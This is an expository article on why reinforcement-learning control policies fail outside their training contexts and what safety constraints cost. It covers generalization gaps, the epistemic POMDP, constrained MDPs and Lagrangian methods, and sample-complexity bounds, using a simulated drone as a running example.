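# Why control policies trained by reinforcement learning fail outside their training conditions, and what problem complexity has to do with it

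## Policies, training conditions and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, simulated racing cars and nuclear fusion experiments. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does next. Policies often score well under their training conditions and then fail when something changes, such as the layout of a room, the weight of a load or the task itself. Training can also work less well as the problem gets harder, especially when the policy has to respect several limits at once, such as an energy budget and a minimum distance from people. It is hard to determine whether these two difficulties are connected, partly because "outside the training conditions" and "complex" each have several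 meanings.

### A drone that has to reach a goal

A simulated drone has to fly from a pad at one end of a room to a marker at the other. Several times a second, a program reads the drone's position and velocity and sets the thrust of its rotors. The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, positions and velocities), a set of actions (rotor thrusts), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward, a number that the environment returns at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

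A state is "Markov" if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, recommends treating this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. For example, if the drone's state included only its position, the same thrust from the same spot could bring it to a halt or send it into a wall, depending on how fast it was already moving. Adding velocity to the state removes the ambiguity.

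Suppose the drone receives a reward of −1 for every step until it touches the marker, and −100 if it crashes. The same chapter mentions the −1 convention for robots in mazes. An episode is one flight, from the pad to the marker or the crash, after which the simulator resets. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged in this way because gusts and sensor noise make flights by the same policy turn out differently.

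Nobody tells the program which thrusts are right. At first its choices are close to random, and the drone mostly hits the floor. The training algorithm records many episodes, estimates which actions led to better returns, and makes those actions more likely. It then repeats the process with new episodes from the updated policy. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a policy helps to generate its own inputs because every action changes the next state, whereas an image classifier receives its inputs from outside. A drone that has learned to fly down the middle of the room gathers little further experience of the corners.

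### Contexts and three kinds of test

So far the drone has had one body and one room, but the simulator can instead pick a new mass, wind speed and arrangement of furniture at the start of each episode and hold them constant until the episode ends. The context is whatever stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) organizes its subject around this idea ("zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in the new conditions). A context can alter the physics, the reward, the starting state and what the policy observes. In the survey's healthcare example, the patient is the context, because patients respond differently to the same treatment.

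The policy may not be able to observe the context directly. For example, a drone that cannot measure its mass has to infer it from how slowly it climbs. Its current sensor readings therefore do not form a complete Markov state, so a memory of the last few seconds is useful.

The training distribution is the range of contexts that training episodes are drawn from and how often each occurs. Suppose the simulator draws the drone's mass uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms and the wind speed uniformly between 0 and 4 metres per second. The mildest test uses new draws from the same ranges, such as a drone of 0.97 kilograms in a wind of 2.3 metres per second, a pair that never came up in training. A policy that fails this test has overfitted to its training contexts. This is most likely when there were few of them, as in Procgen, a suite of video games whose standard protocol trains on 200 fixed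 levels and tests on the full range.

Sampling from the training distribution could never produce a 1.6-kilogram drone, and only contexts of this sort are out-of-distribution (OOD) in the strict sense. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. During training they varied one car's engine power and mass between 75 and 125 percent of the default values, then tested from 50 to 150 percent. Only about a quarter of the tested region of power and mass lies inside the training region.

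A test can fall outside the training distribution even when each of its parameter values appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues describe a simulator that varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two familiar values in a way that training never did, which they call combinatorial interpolation to distinguish it from extrapolation, where a value itself is new. The pair is strictly OOD because it had no chance of occurring in training, but a tester who checked the two ranges separately would miss this. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses a coarser scheme, with one set of contexts for training, one for in-distribution "interpolation" tests and one for OOD "extrapolation" tests.

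An opponent or a search algorithm can also choose the context. A program might try thousands of combinations of mass, wind and furniture and keep the ones in which the drone crashes. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against such a choice as looking for the policy with the highest reward under the worst possible adversarial setting. The contexts found this way can still lie within the training ranges. A crash at 1.19 kilograms and 3.9 metres per second with a lamp beside the pad, for example, comes from a context that was rare in the training distribution but part of it. Random draws measure average performance, while a search measures something close to the minimum. A policy that crashes in one context out of a thousand succeeds 99.9 percent of the time on random draws but fails every time against a search that finds the bad context.

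Researchers apply "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to all of these and more. The formal definition that Grooten and colleagues give requires only that training and test contexts do not overlap, so random draws from the training distribution that were not used in training would also qualify. Their tests are OOD because they chose test contexts from wider ranges in one experiment and used the most unusual 20 percent of about 500 car models in another. Mittag and colleagues extend the term to sensor faults, delayed observations and changes in dynamics that begin mid-episode. Under the definition of Kirk and colleagues, these are not contexts, because a context stays fixed throughout an episode.

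*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes part of the confusion over terminology to the lack of labels in reinforcement learning data. Other branches of machine learning define types of shift using inputs and labels. Without labels, "OOD detection" and "anomaly detection" have come to be used interchangeably, with definitions that seem to conflict. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) still noted the lack of a comprehensive definition. The first thing to check when a paper reports an OOD failure is therefore how its test contexts were chosen.

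### The generalization gap

The usual measure of how well a policy carries over is the generalization gap:

gap = expected return on training contexts − expected return on unseen contexts

A large gap between performance in training and unseen contexts is a warning, but both good and bad policies can have a small one. For example, drone A might reach its marker in 95 percent of flights in training contexts and 80 percent in unseen ones, a gap of 15 points. Drone B, which has learned almost nothing, might reach the marker by chance in 12 percent of training flights and 11 percent of the others, a gap of 1 point. Judged by the gap alone, B generalizes far better than A, even though A succeeds far more often in unseen contexts.

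Milder versions occur in real results. On the Nürburgring track, Grooten and colleagues tested a policy that reads its own recent observations and actions. It completed laps with 97.5 percent of the training cars and 86.7 percent of the unusual ones. A policy trained by a two-stage method called Rapid Motor Adaptation completed laps with 88.0 and 78.0 percent. The gaps are nearly equal, at 10.8 and 10.0 points, but the second policy has the slightly smaller gap even though it failed with more cars in both groups.

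Kirk and colleagues also point out that the test contexts may be easier or harder than the training ones. If the unseen rooms contain less furniture, the gap between training and test performance shrinks, or even turns negative, without the policy being any better. They recommend using performance on the test contexts as the main measure, and the gap as a tie-breaker or for users who above all need assurance that performance in deployment will not fall far short of performance in training.

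### Constraints and their price

If people stand in the room, the quickest route to the marker may pass close to their heads. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each near miss, but would have to guess its size. With too small a penalty the near misses pay for themselves in speed; with too large a one the drone may never leave its pad. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer state a limit instead. Besides the reward it has one or more costs, which add up over an episode just as rewards do, and the problem becomes:

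maximize J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i = 1, …, m

Here π is the policy, J(π) its expected return, Jᵢ(π) its expected total of the i-th cost, dᵢ the limit on that cost and m the number of constraints. For the drone, one cost might count the steps spent within half a metre of a person and another the energy used. The framework goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, which Routledge, its publisher, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. (Kirk and colleagues also write "CMDP", but for *contextual* MDP, a different thing, and the two literatures share the abbreviation without sharing much else.)

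*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reports Altman's result that the optimal policy of a finite CMDP may have to randomize. For example, suppose the drone has two routes and we ignore discounting. The corridor takes 20 steps, 10 of them too close to people. The detour takes 40 steps and disturbs nobody. If the limit is an average of 4 close steps per flight, the drone can't always take the corridor, but always taking the detour would be slower than necessary. The best policy takes the corridor with probability 0.4, which averages exactly 4 close steps and 32 total steps per flight.

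Two flights in five therefore run far over the limit even though the policy as a whole obeys it. Where that is unacceptable, designers need another kind of constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues list several, including limits that must hold at every step (such as a maximum torque on a robot's joint), caps on the probability of an irreversible failure, and limits on the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. Training a policy is much harder under per-step limits, and many systems enforce them with a safety filter outside the policy.

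The most common way to train under a CMDP uses a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight λ on the cost. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. Periodically, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and changes λ in proportion to the difference, so λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls, but never below zero, while the policy meets it with room to spare. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same scheme as a contest in which the policy is updated to raise the penalized return and the multiplier is updated to lower it. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

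For the drone, λ starts at 0. The corridor then scores −20 and the detour −40, so the drone takes the corridor and exceeds the limit, which raises λ. At λ = 2 the routes tie, because the penalty for the corridor's 10 close steps is now 20. Just above 2, the detour scores higher, so the drone takes it and has no close steps. λ then falls until the corridor scores higher again.

Real policies change more gradually than this, and the multiplier can settle. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) shows a run for a city-scale ride-hailing system in which the multiplier began near zero, rose steadily while the policy violated a limit on service quality, and then stayed within a narrow band. However, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a run on a simulated robot task in which the multiplier and the constrained quantity both swung up and down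 throughout training. The ordinary update accumulates past violations, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as the constrained quantity is over the limit, even when that quantity is already falling. The paper's remedy is to make the multiplier also respond to the size of the present violation and to its trend.

The CMDP averages over contexts as well as flights, so a policy can meet the limit in training and exceed it when the mix of contexts changes. Suppose a policy spends 1 close step per flight in light wind and 20 in strong wind, and one training flight in ten has strong wind. The average is 2.9, below the limit of 4. In a week when every flight has strong wind, the average rises to 20, five times the limit, even though the policy was trained in strong wind too.

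### Three meanings of "complex"

People may call a control problem complex because of the number and kind of its constraints. The number alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A rule to stay half a metre from people already implies a rule to stay 30 centimetres from them, so adding the second rule makes the problem no harder. But a rule to fly below head height may conflict with the half-metre rule in a crowded room. Even a single constraint can be severe if its limit drops from 4 close steps to 0.1. The number of constraints, the conflict between them and their strictness can each change without the other two changing.

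Others use "complexity" to mean the difficulty of the environment, with or without constraints. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, describe two classical sources of this difficulty. Some states may be hard to reach, which theorists measure by the diameter of the MDP, the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart under the fastest policy for that trip. Good actions may also be hard to tell from bad ones, when the best action in a state earns only slightly more return than the next best. Both measures come from problems small enough to treat every state separately. When Conserva and colleagues compared them with the performance of a deep learning agent, the measures predicted performance poorly because they leave out the form of the input. The same task can be far harder from camera images than from a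 short list of coordinates.

Claims about safety can confuse the two senses of complexity. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that one family of constrained methods learned safe behaviour well on robots with few moving parts but struggled once "task complexity" passed a threshold. Complexity here refers to the robot's body and surroundings, so the finding doesn't measure the effect of giving the same robot a second or third constraint.

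Complexity can also mean the variety of contexts a policy has to cope with, such as different masses, winds and rooms. More variety in training gives one policy more cases to fit, which could slow learning. But Kirk and colleagues expect it to make unseen contexts easier to handle, especially when training covers a wide range of the property that the test will extend. A claim that complexity harms generalization could therefore be true of constraints or difficult environments but false of varied contexts.

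## Theory: why success in training does not carry over

A drone that trained in 200 rooms has seen only a sample of the rooms it could face. Many rules for flying work equally well in those 200 rooms but would steer the drone differently in a new one, and the training score can't show which of them will work there. Any learning program has this problem, including one that labels photographs. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, argues that the problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because a controller acts many times in an episode and can either repeat an early mistake or correct it. The article summarizes a paper that Ghosh wrote with Jad Rahme and four other researchers.

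### When the best training policy is the wrong one

The paper describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in whatever zoo it enters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works in 95 percent of zoos. It can also read a picture of the zoo's map, which marks the right enclosure unambiguously. With a limited set of training zoos, the robot can learn to interpret every map, so map-reading always succeeds in training and beats peeking. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5 percent of them, training has favoured the worse strategy.

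The researchers found the same kind of failure in a guessing game. The agent sees an image and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one brings a penalty and the agent must guess again. The agent learned to label its training images correctly on the first guess. When its first guess about a new image was wrong, it kept repeating that guess, because the image had not changed and the policy had no memory of its earlier guess. Ghosh describes similar behaviour in mazes, where a trained agent that runs into a wall may keep doing so until the episode ends.

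An invented example illustrates how much this can hurt performance. Suppose there are ten labels, the first guess is right for 80 percent of new images, each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and a policy gets at most 20 guesses per image. A policy that repeats its first guess incurs no penalty on 80 percent of images and a penalty of 20 on the rest, for an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4. Another policy makes the same first guess but eliminates each label that proves wrong. If the nine remaining labels are equally likely after a wrong first guess, it makes 4 more wrong guesses on average, so its average penalty is 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1.

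The two policies recognize images equally well. On training images, the first guess is always right, so both have zero loss and training gives no reason to prefer the better one. They would also tie if the game allowed only one guess, as in ordinary image classification. Each additional guess allowed adds 0.2 to the loss from repetition, while the average loss from elimination never exceeds 1. The same rate of recognition errors can therefore lead to a much larger loss in a longer task.

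### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state. The guessing game doesn't look like one, because the image determines the label. But many labelling rules agree on all the training images and differ on new ones, and the agent can't see which rule is correct. Ghosh and the other researchers call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to knowledge. Its construction has four steps:

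1. Choose a prior, which assigns a probability to every environment M that the agent might face, before any training.
2. Update the prior with the training data D, using Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior P(M | D), which gives weight only to environments consistent with the data.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the posterior and place the agent in it.
4. Let the agent observe states and rewards as usual, without telling it which environment it is in.

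If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M, then the paper's central proposition is:

expected test-time return of π = Σ_M P(M | D) × J_M(π) = return of π in the epistemic POMDP

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. If the posterior correctly describes the uncertainty about the test environment, then averaging over it gives the expected test-time return. So a policy generalizes as well as possible, on average, exactly when it is optimal in the epistemic POMDP. Ordinary training looks for the best policy in an MDP, which can be a very different policy.

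Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. In a POMDP, memory can help, as when the guessing agent eliminates a label, and an agent without memory can benefit from randomness instead. In the invented case, suppose a memoryless policy picks its favourite label 55 percent of the time and spreads its other guesses evenly over the remaining nine. Its average penalty is about 3.1 per new image, compared with 4 for always repeating the favourite. On training images, however, its average penalty is about 0.8 and repetition incurs none, so training pushes the policy towards repetition, which does worse on new images.

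When the environment is uncertain, the best policy may even take an action that is suboptimal in every possible environment. Suppose a drone has to leave through one of two doors, and the colour of a lamp indicates which is open. The lamp was never yellow in training, so yellow could mean left or right. Going straight through the open door gives a return of −10, and hitting the closed one gives −100. The drone can also rise first to look over the wall, which takes 4 steps and lowers the return by 4. Looking is suboptimal whichever door yellow indicates, because going straight through the open one gives a higher return. But if the two meanings are equally likely, guessing gives an average return of −55 and looking first gives −14.

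This reasoning belongs to an older tradition of work on Bayes-adaptive MDPs, a framework for agents that learn about their environment while acting in it. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) classifies the epistemic POMDP as a Bayes-adaptive MDP that emphasizes performance at test time. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting rule that an agent should explore when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action.

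### Does acting on the theory help?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for most interesting tasks, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an ensemble, a group of separately trained policies, in a method called LEEP. Each policy trains on a different subset of the training levels, with an extra term in its objective that rewards agreement with the rest of the group. LEEP takes the action the policies agree on, or effectively picks at random among the actions they choose when they disagree. It therefore gets some of the benefit of randomness without using memory.

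Ghosh reports that LEEP generalized better than PPO, a standard training algorithm, on four games from the Procgen suite, but calls LEEP "only a crude approximation". *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on all 16 Procgen games. On unseen levels, LEEP scored higher in Maze (6.6 against 5.6), Heist (4.5 against 2.4) and BigFish (4.9 against 2.9). PPO scored higher in the other 13, sometimes by a wide margin, as in StarPilot (24.9 against 3.2).

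But LEEP also did badly on StarPilot's training levels, where it scored 5.3 and PPO scored 29.0. Because LEEP hadn't learned the game, this result is evidence against it as a training method but provides little evidence about the theory. Maze is a better test because LEEP learned its training levels well, as did the four other methods that Zisselman and colleagues compared it with. An agent that solves every maze scores 10.

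| Method in Maze | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, with random actions when its members disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Randomness helped a little, as the theory predicts. Memory alone did not help, which may seem to contradict the theory, but an experiment by Zisselman and colleagues suggests an explanation. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible, so that it saw only its own position. The agent could have learned a general method of searching, but it memorized its training routes instead. It solved 85 percent of the training mazes and did no better than an untrained policy on new ones. An agent that has only 128 mazes to tell apart can identify the current one after a few bumps into walls. Memory helps an agent work out which environment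 it is in, but ordinary training teaches it to choose only among those it has already met.

Zisselman and colleagues' method, ExpGen, trains one policy only to explore, rewarding it for visiting as many different states as possible. It also trains an ensemble of ten policies on the game's usual reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps. Exploration carried over well. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy's own score was only 1.7 percent lower on unseen mazes, while the score of a policy trained to reach the goal dropped by 38.8 percent.

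This is good evidence that acting on uncertainty helps in mazes, but not that uncertainty about the environment explains most failures to generalize. In BigFish, methods that train the policy to ignore irrelevant visual details did far better than either LEEP or ExpGen on its own. One of them, IDAAC, scored 18.5, against 4.9 for LEEP and 6.0 for ExpGen. A policy distracted by the colour of a fish needs to learn that colour is irrelevant, and exploring the level is an indirect way to learn this.

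### How many training environments are enough?

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that whether adding training environments fixes poor generalization depends on the goal. One possible goal is a policy whose average return is within ε of the best that any single policy could achieve across the whole distribution of environments. The number of training environments required then grows in proportion to 1/ε², multiplied by a measure of how many meaningfully different policies the learner can choose from. Halving ε takes about four times as many environments, the same rate as in supervised learning, where programs learn from labelled examples.

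That result only seems to conflict with Ghosh's claim that generalization is fundamentally harder in reinforcement learning, because the two use different baselines. Ye and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best policy that chooses its action from the current state and the step number, without remembering what happened earlier in the episode. That policy may itself be poor. In the guessing game, for example, it couldn't use earlier guesses to eliminate labels.

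If the goal is instead to come close to the best policy for each individual environment, Ye and colleagues proved that no amount of training can guarantee success in general. For example, suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, once. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and nothing the agent observes indicates which is which. If each button gives the reward in half of the environments, every policy gets 0.5 on average, while the best policy for each environment would get 1 there. Even if unlimited training taught the agent the exact distribution of environments, it still could not tell which one it was in. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the same impossibility applies to policies trained entirely on recorded data.

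Practice in the test environment removes this barrier, but it also makes earlier training less useful, because an agent with enough practice can learn about its environment directly. Ye and colleagues constructed cases in which even perfect knowledge of the distribution reduces the total shortfall by at most a factor of 16 as the number of practice episodes grows without limit. Earlier training can help much more when practice is short, as it is for most physical robots.

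One might hope that generalization is easy when the environments closely resemble one another. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, show that this hope is only partly justified. They consider episodes of H steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for the same state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most ξᵣ and the probabilities of the next states by at most ξₜ (measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap). A classical result called the Simulation Lemma then limits how much the return of any given policy can change:

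difference in return ≤ H × (ξᵣ + ξₜ)

If a task has 100 steps and both quantities differ by 0.0001, a policy's return can change by at most 0.02, so training in one environment is enough. If both differ by 0.01, the limit is 2, which is no help when returns can't exceed 1. A difference that is harmless in a short task may matter in a long one.

Malik and colleagues proved that differences of around 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, can make generalization extremely hard. They constructed environments with identical, deterministic dynamics and slightly different rewards. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, and one policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. But the number of queries needed to find a policy close to the best one overall can grow exponentially with H, if the description of states and actions is detailed enough. With two actions and 50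 steps, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible routes. The policy that works everywhere corresponds to one of them, and solving the environments one at a time gives almost no information about which one.

This difficulty has a different cause from the one Ghosh describes. The learner in the proof can sample unlimited environments, so the obstacle is finding a good policy. Malik and colleagues also show that this obstacle disappears when the environments share deterministic dynamics and one policy is nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never reach itself. A learner can then build the policy one step at a time by averaging each action's value over a sample of environments, and the number of queries grows only polynomially. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting, and their hardness result covers only the worst case. It rules out a general guarantee based on similarity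 alone, but ordinary control tasks may be much easier than the environments in the proof.

### Contexts outside the training distribution

Most of this theory concerns new draws from the distribution that produced the training environments. Ye and colleagues explicitly leave out-of-distribution generalization open. The epistemic POMDP is more flexible, because its prior can include environments that training could never produce, but its guarantee depends on how realistic that prior is. For example, suppose the drone that trained at masses between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms has to fly at 1.6. If the prior gave heavier drones a realistic probability, the average already includes them and the proposition still holds. If the prior gave them zero probability, return in the epistemic POMDP doesn't indicate how the policy will perform at 1.6 kilograms. Observations during the flight can't correct this,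 because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the observations, which leaves it at zero.

A prior can also include a context but give it too little weight to affect the policy. Suppose the probability of a 1.6-kilogram drone is one in 1,000, and a change to the policy adds 1 point of return at every other mass and subtracts 500 at 1.6 kilograms. The change raises the average return by 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5 points, so the Bayes-optimal policy includes it. In a test using only 1.6-kilogram drones, the same change would lower the average return by 500 points.

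Designers can guard against this by maximizing return in the worst plausible environment, but the agent may then miss better options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The training data covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the familiar arm. An agent trained on the average over plausible payout rates tried the other arm briefly and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the unfamiliar arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better. Both approaches still depend on a set of plausible environments, and neither guarantees performance outside that set.

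Some newer theory extends beyond the training distribution by assuming a known relation between old and new contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates changes in the dynamics and rewards as linear near a training context. For the drone, this would mean using flights at 1.2 kilograms to generate approximate data for 1.25 kilograms. The approximation holds only near the training context, so it helps less at 1.6 kilograms. It also helps less where a small increase in weight suddenly makes the rotors stall.

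Symmetry can help a policy work further from its training conditions. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot arm whose shoulder sits at one of four positions around a goal during training, 90 degrees apart, and anywhere on the circle during testing. The correct movement relative to the arm is the same in every position. The researchers trained new networks to imitate an already trained policy, a process called distillation, and averaged the networks' outputs. Their bound on test performance improves with more networks, more varied training states, and a smaller distance between any test position and the nearest training position. For rotations in a plane, that distance is at most 0.77 with four training positions and 0.39 with eight. The proof requires that small differences between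 states do not grow much from one step to the next, which is not true of many robots when they make or lose contact with the ground. However, ensembles and varied data also helped in experiments that did not meet the proof's assumptions.

None of these guarantees includes a safety limit, and the best response to uncertainty may violate one. Zisselman and colleagues warn that test-time exploration needs safeguards wherever a wrong action can lead to disaster. If looking over the wall requires the drone to spend 5 steps within half a metre of people, a limit of 4 such steps per flight means it cannot always look first. Training would not reveal this conflict if every lamp in the training set were familiar, because the drone would never need to look.

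## Theory: what extra constraints cost

Safety constraints can increase the data and computation needed to find a good policy, even when the policy never leaves its training conditions. In theory, the increase depends mainly on how much room the constraints leave and whether small violations are acceptable. The number of constraints matters less, except when they have to hold at every moment.

### Several constraints at once

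With a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ for each of m constraints, the penalized return is:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ × (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

The constrained problem is equivalent to:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

If a policy exceeds limit i, raising λᵢ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot attain the outer maximum. If a policy meets every limit, the lowest possible L is its return. The solution is a saddle point, a policy and a set of multipliers where changing only the policy cannot raise L and changing only the multipliers cannot lower it.

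The drone from the first section can take a corridor (20 steps, 10 of them too close to people) or a detour (40 steps, none too close), and it may average at most 4 close steps per flight. The corridor has L = −20 − 6λ and the detour has L = −40 + 4λ. The larger of these two values is minimized at λ = 2, where both equal −32. The best policy that meets the limit takes the corridor with probability 0.4, and its return is also −32.

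Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, search for the saddle point as follows:

1. Sample every state and action many times in a simulator, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Set all multipliers to 0.
3. Find the best policy for an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus each cost times its multiplier.
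4. Update each multiplier from the difference between cost and limit, keeping it between 0 and a fixed maximum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The final policy picks one of the resulting policies at random.

Step 3 is an ordinary MDP regardless of the number of constraints, but extra constraints increase the number of repetitions, which grows with m² in the version that allows small violations. The repetitions reuse the same data, so they require more computation but no new samples.

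### Why a fixed penalty can fail

Even if a designer knew the right multipliers, building them into the reward and training as usual could fail when the best compliant policy has to randomize, as with the drone. Fixing the multipliers turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which never requires randomness. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls relying on this approach the scalarization fallacy.

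No fixed λ gives the right mixture of the two routes a higher penalized return than both routes on their own. At λ = 2, every mixture has the same penalized return, so a program that solves the ordinary MDP could output "always take the corridor", which breaks the limit, or "always take the detour", which is 8 steps slower than necessary.

The fallacy matters because designers often have good reasons to state limits separately. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that multiple objectives are usually the easiest way for people to specify the problems they want to solve. Moskovitz and colleagues note an exception for extreme limits. If the drone may never come close to anyone, any λ above 2 produces the right policy of always taking the detour.

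Updating the multipliers during training solves only part of the problem. With standard gradient methods, the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, and the last one may be far from optimal. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with an upper limit on its height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground.

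In a small problem, one can store all the policies and choose among them at random, as Buckley and colleagues do. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour, so it cannot replace this method. ReLOAD instead changes the updates, replacing each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that the last policy then converges in small problems if both the policy and the multipliers use the modified update. They also gave a case where modifying only one is not enough.

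### The number of constraints

Most theoretical work on how much more data it takes to learn a policy under more constraints assumes S states, A actions and a simulator that can produce a next state from any state and action. The constraints are limits on expected costs. The aim is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose return is within ε of that of the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The policy may exceed each limit by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but may not exceed any limit under strict feasibility.

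Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that, under relaxed feasibility, the number of samples needed with one constraint grows in proportion to SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as without constraints, apart from logarithmic factors. Buckley and colleagues extended the analysis to m constraints. Their bound for relaxed feasibility grows with m, and their bound for strict feasibility grows with m³/ζ², where ζ is the Slater constant, a measure of how much room the constraints leave.

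*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) used a different algorithm and obtained much slower growth for relaxed feasibility. Buckley and colleagues summarize the dependence as log(m/δ). The table shows how each bound changes when the number of constraints rises from 2 to 6, with δ = 0.05 and everything else, including ζ, held fixed.

| Bound | Violations allowed | Growth with m | Growth with S | From 2 to 6 constraints |
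|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | Up to ε | m | S | × 3 |
| Buckley and colleagues | None | m³ | S | × 27 |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | Up to ε | log(m/δ) | S² | × 1.3 |

The full formula of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows even more slowly with the number of constraints, because the logarithm also contains the number of states, actions and steps. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, going from 2 to 6 constraints increases the result by less than 4 percent. They conclude that the number of constraints is not a major concern.

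The logarithm comes from requiring all m cost estimates to be accurate at once. If each estimate has a probability of at most δ/m of being badly wrong, the chance that any of them is badly wrong is at most δ. Reducing each estimate's chance of being badly wrong from δ to δ/m takes extra data that grows only in proportion to log m.

However, this slowly growing bound includes the square of the number of states, which makes it about 1,000 times larger with 1,000 states, before any constraints are added. As Buckley and colleagues point out, people usually design constraints by hand, so there are far fewer constraints than states. For six constraints and 1,000 states, their relaxed bound is therefore much lower, even though it grows faster with m.

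The factor of 27 is also weak evidence that extra constraints require much more data, because it comes from an upper bound on the data one particular algorithm needs. That algorithm might need less, and another might do better. Buckley and colleagues trace the cube to their proof, which restricts each multiplier to a grid of values and has to cover every combination. With k values for each of m multipliers, there are kᵐ combinations. The logarithm of this number is proportional to m. The proof squares the logarithm, and another factor of m brings the total to m³.

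An earlier algorithm by Qinbo Bai and four co-authors has a bound that grows only linearly with m under strict feasibility, so Buckley and colleagues suspect that the m³ factor is avoidable. But the earlier bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. At that value, the m³ bound is still lower for fewer than 10 constraints, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither Buckley and colleagues nor HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs more data as m grows.

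### The room that constraints leave

There is much stronger evidence that narrow margins are expensive. The Slater constant is the margin by which the best available policy can satisfy all constraints at once:

ζ = max over π of [ min over i of (dᵢ − Jᵢ(π)) ]

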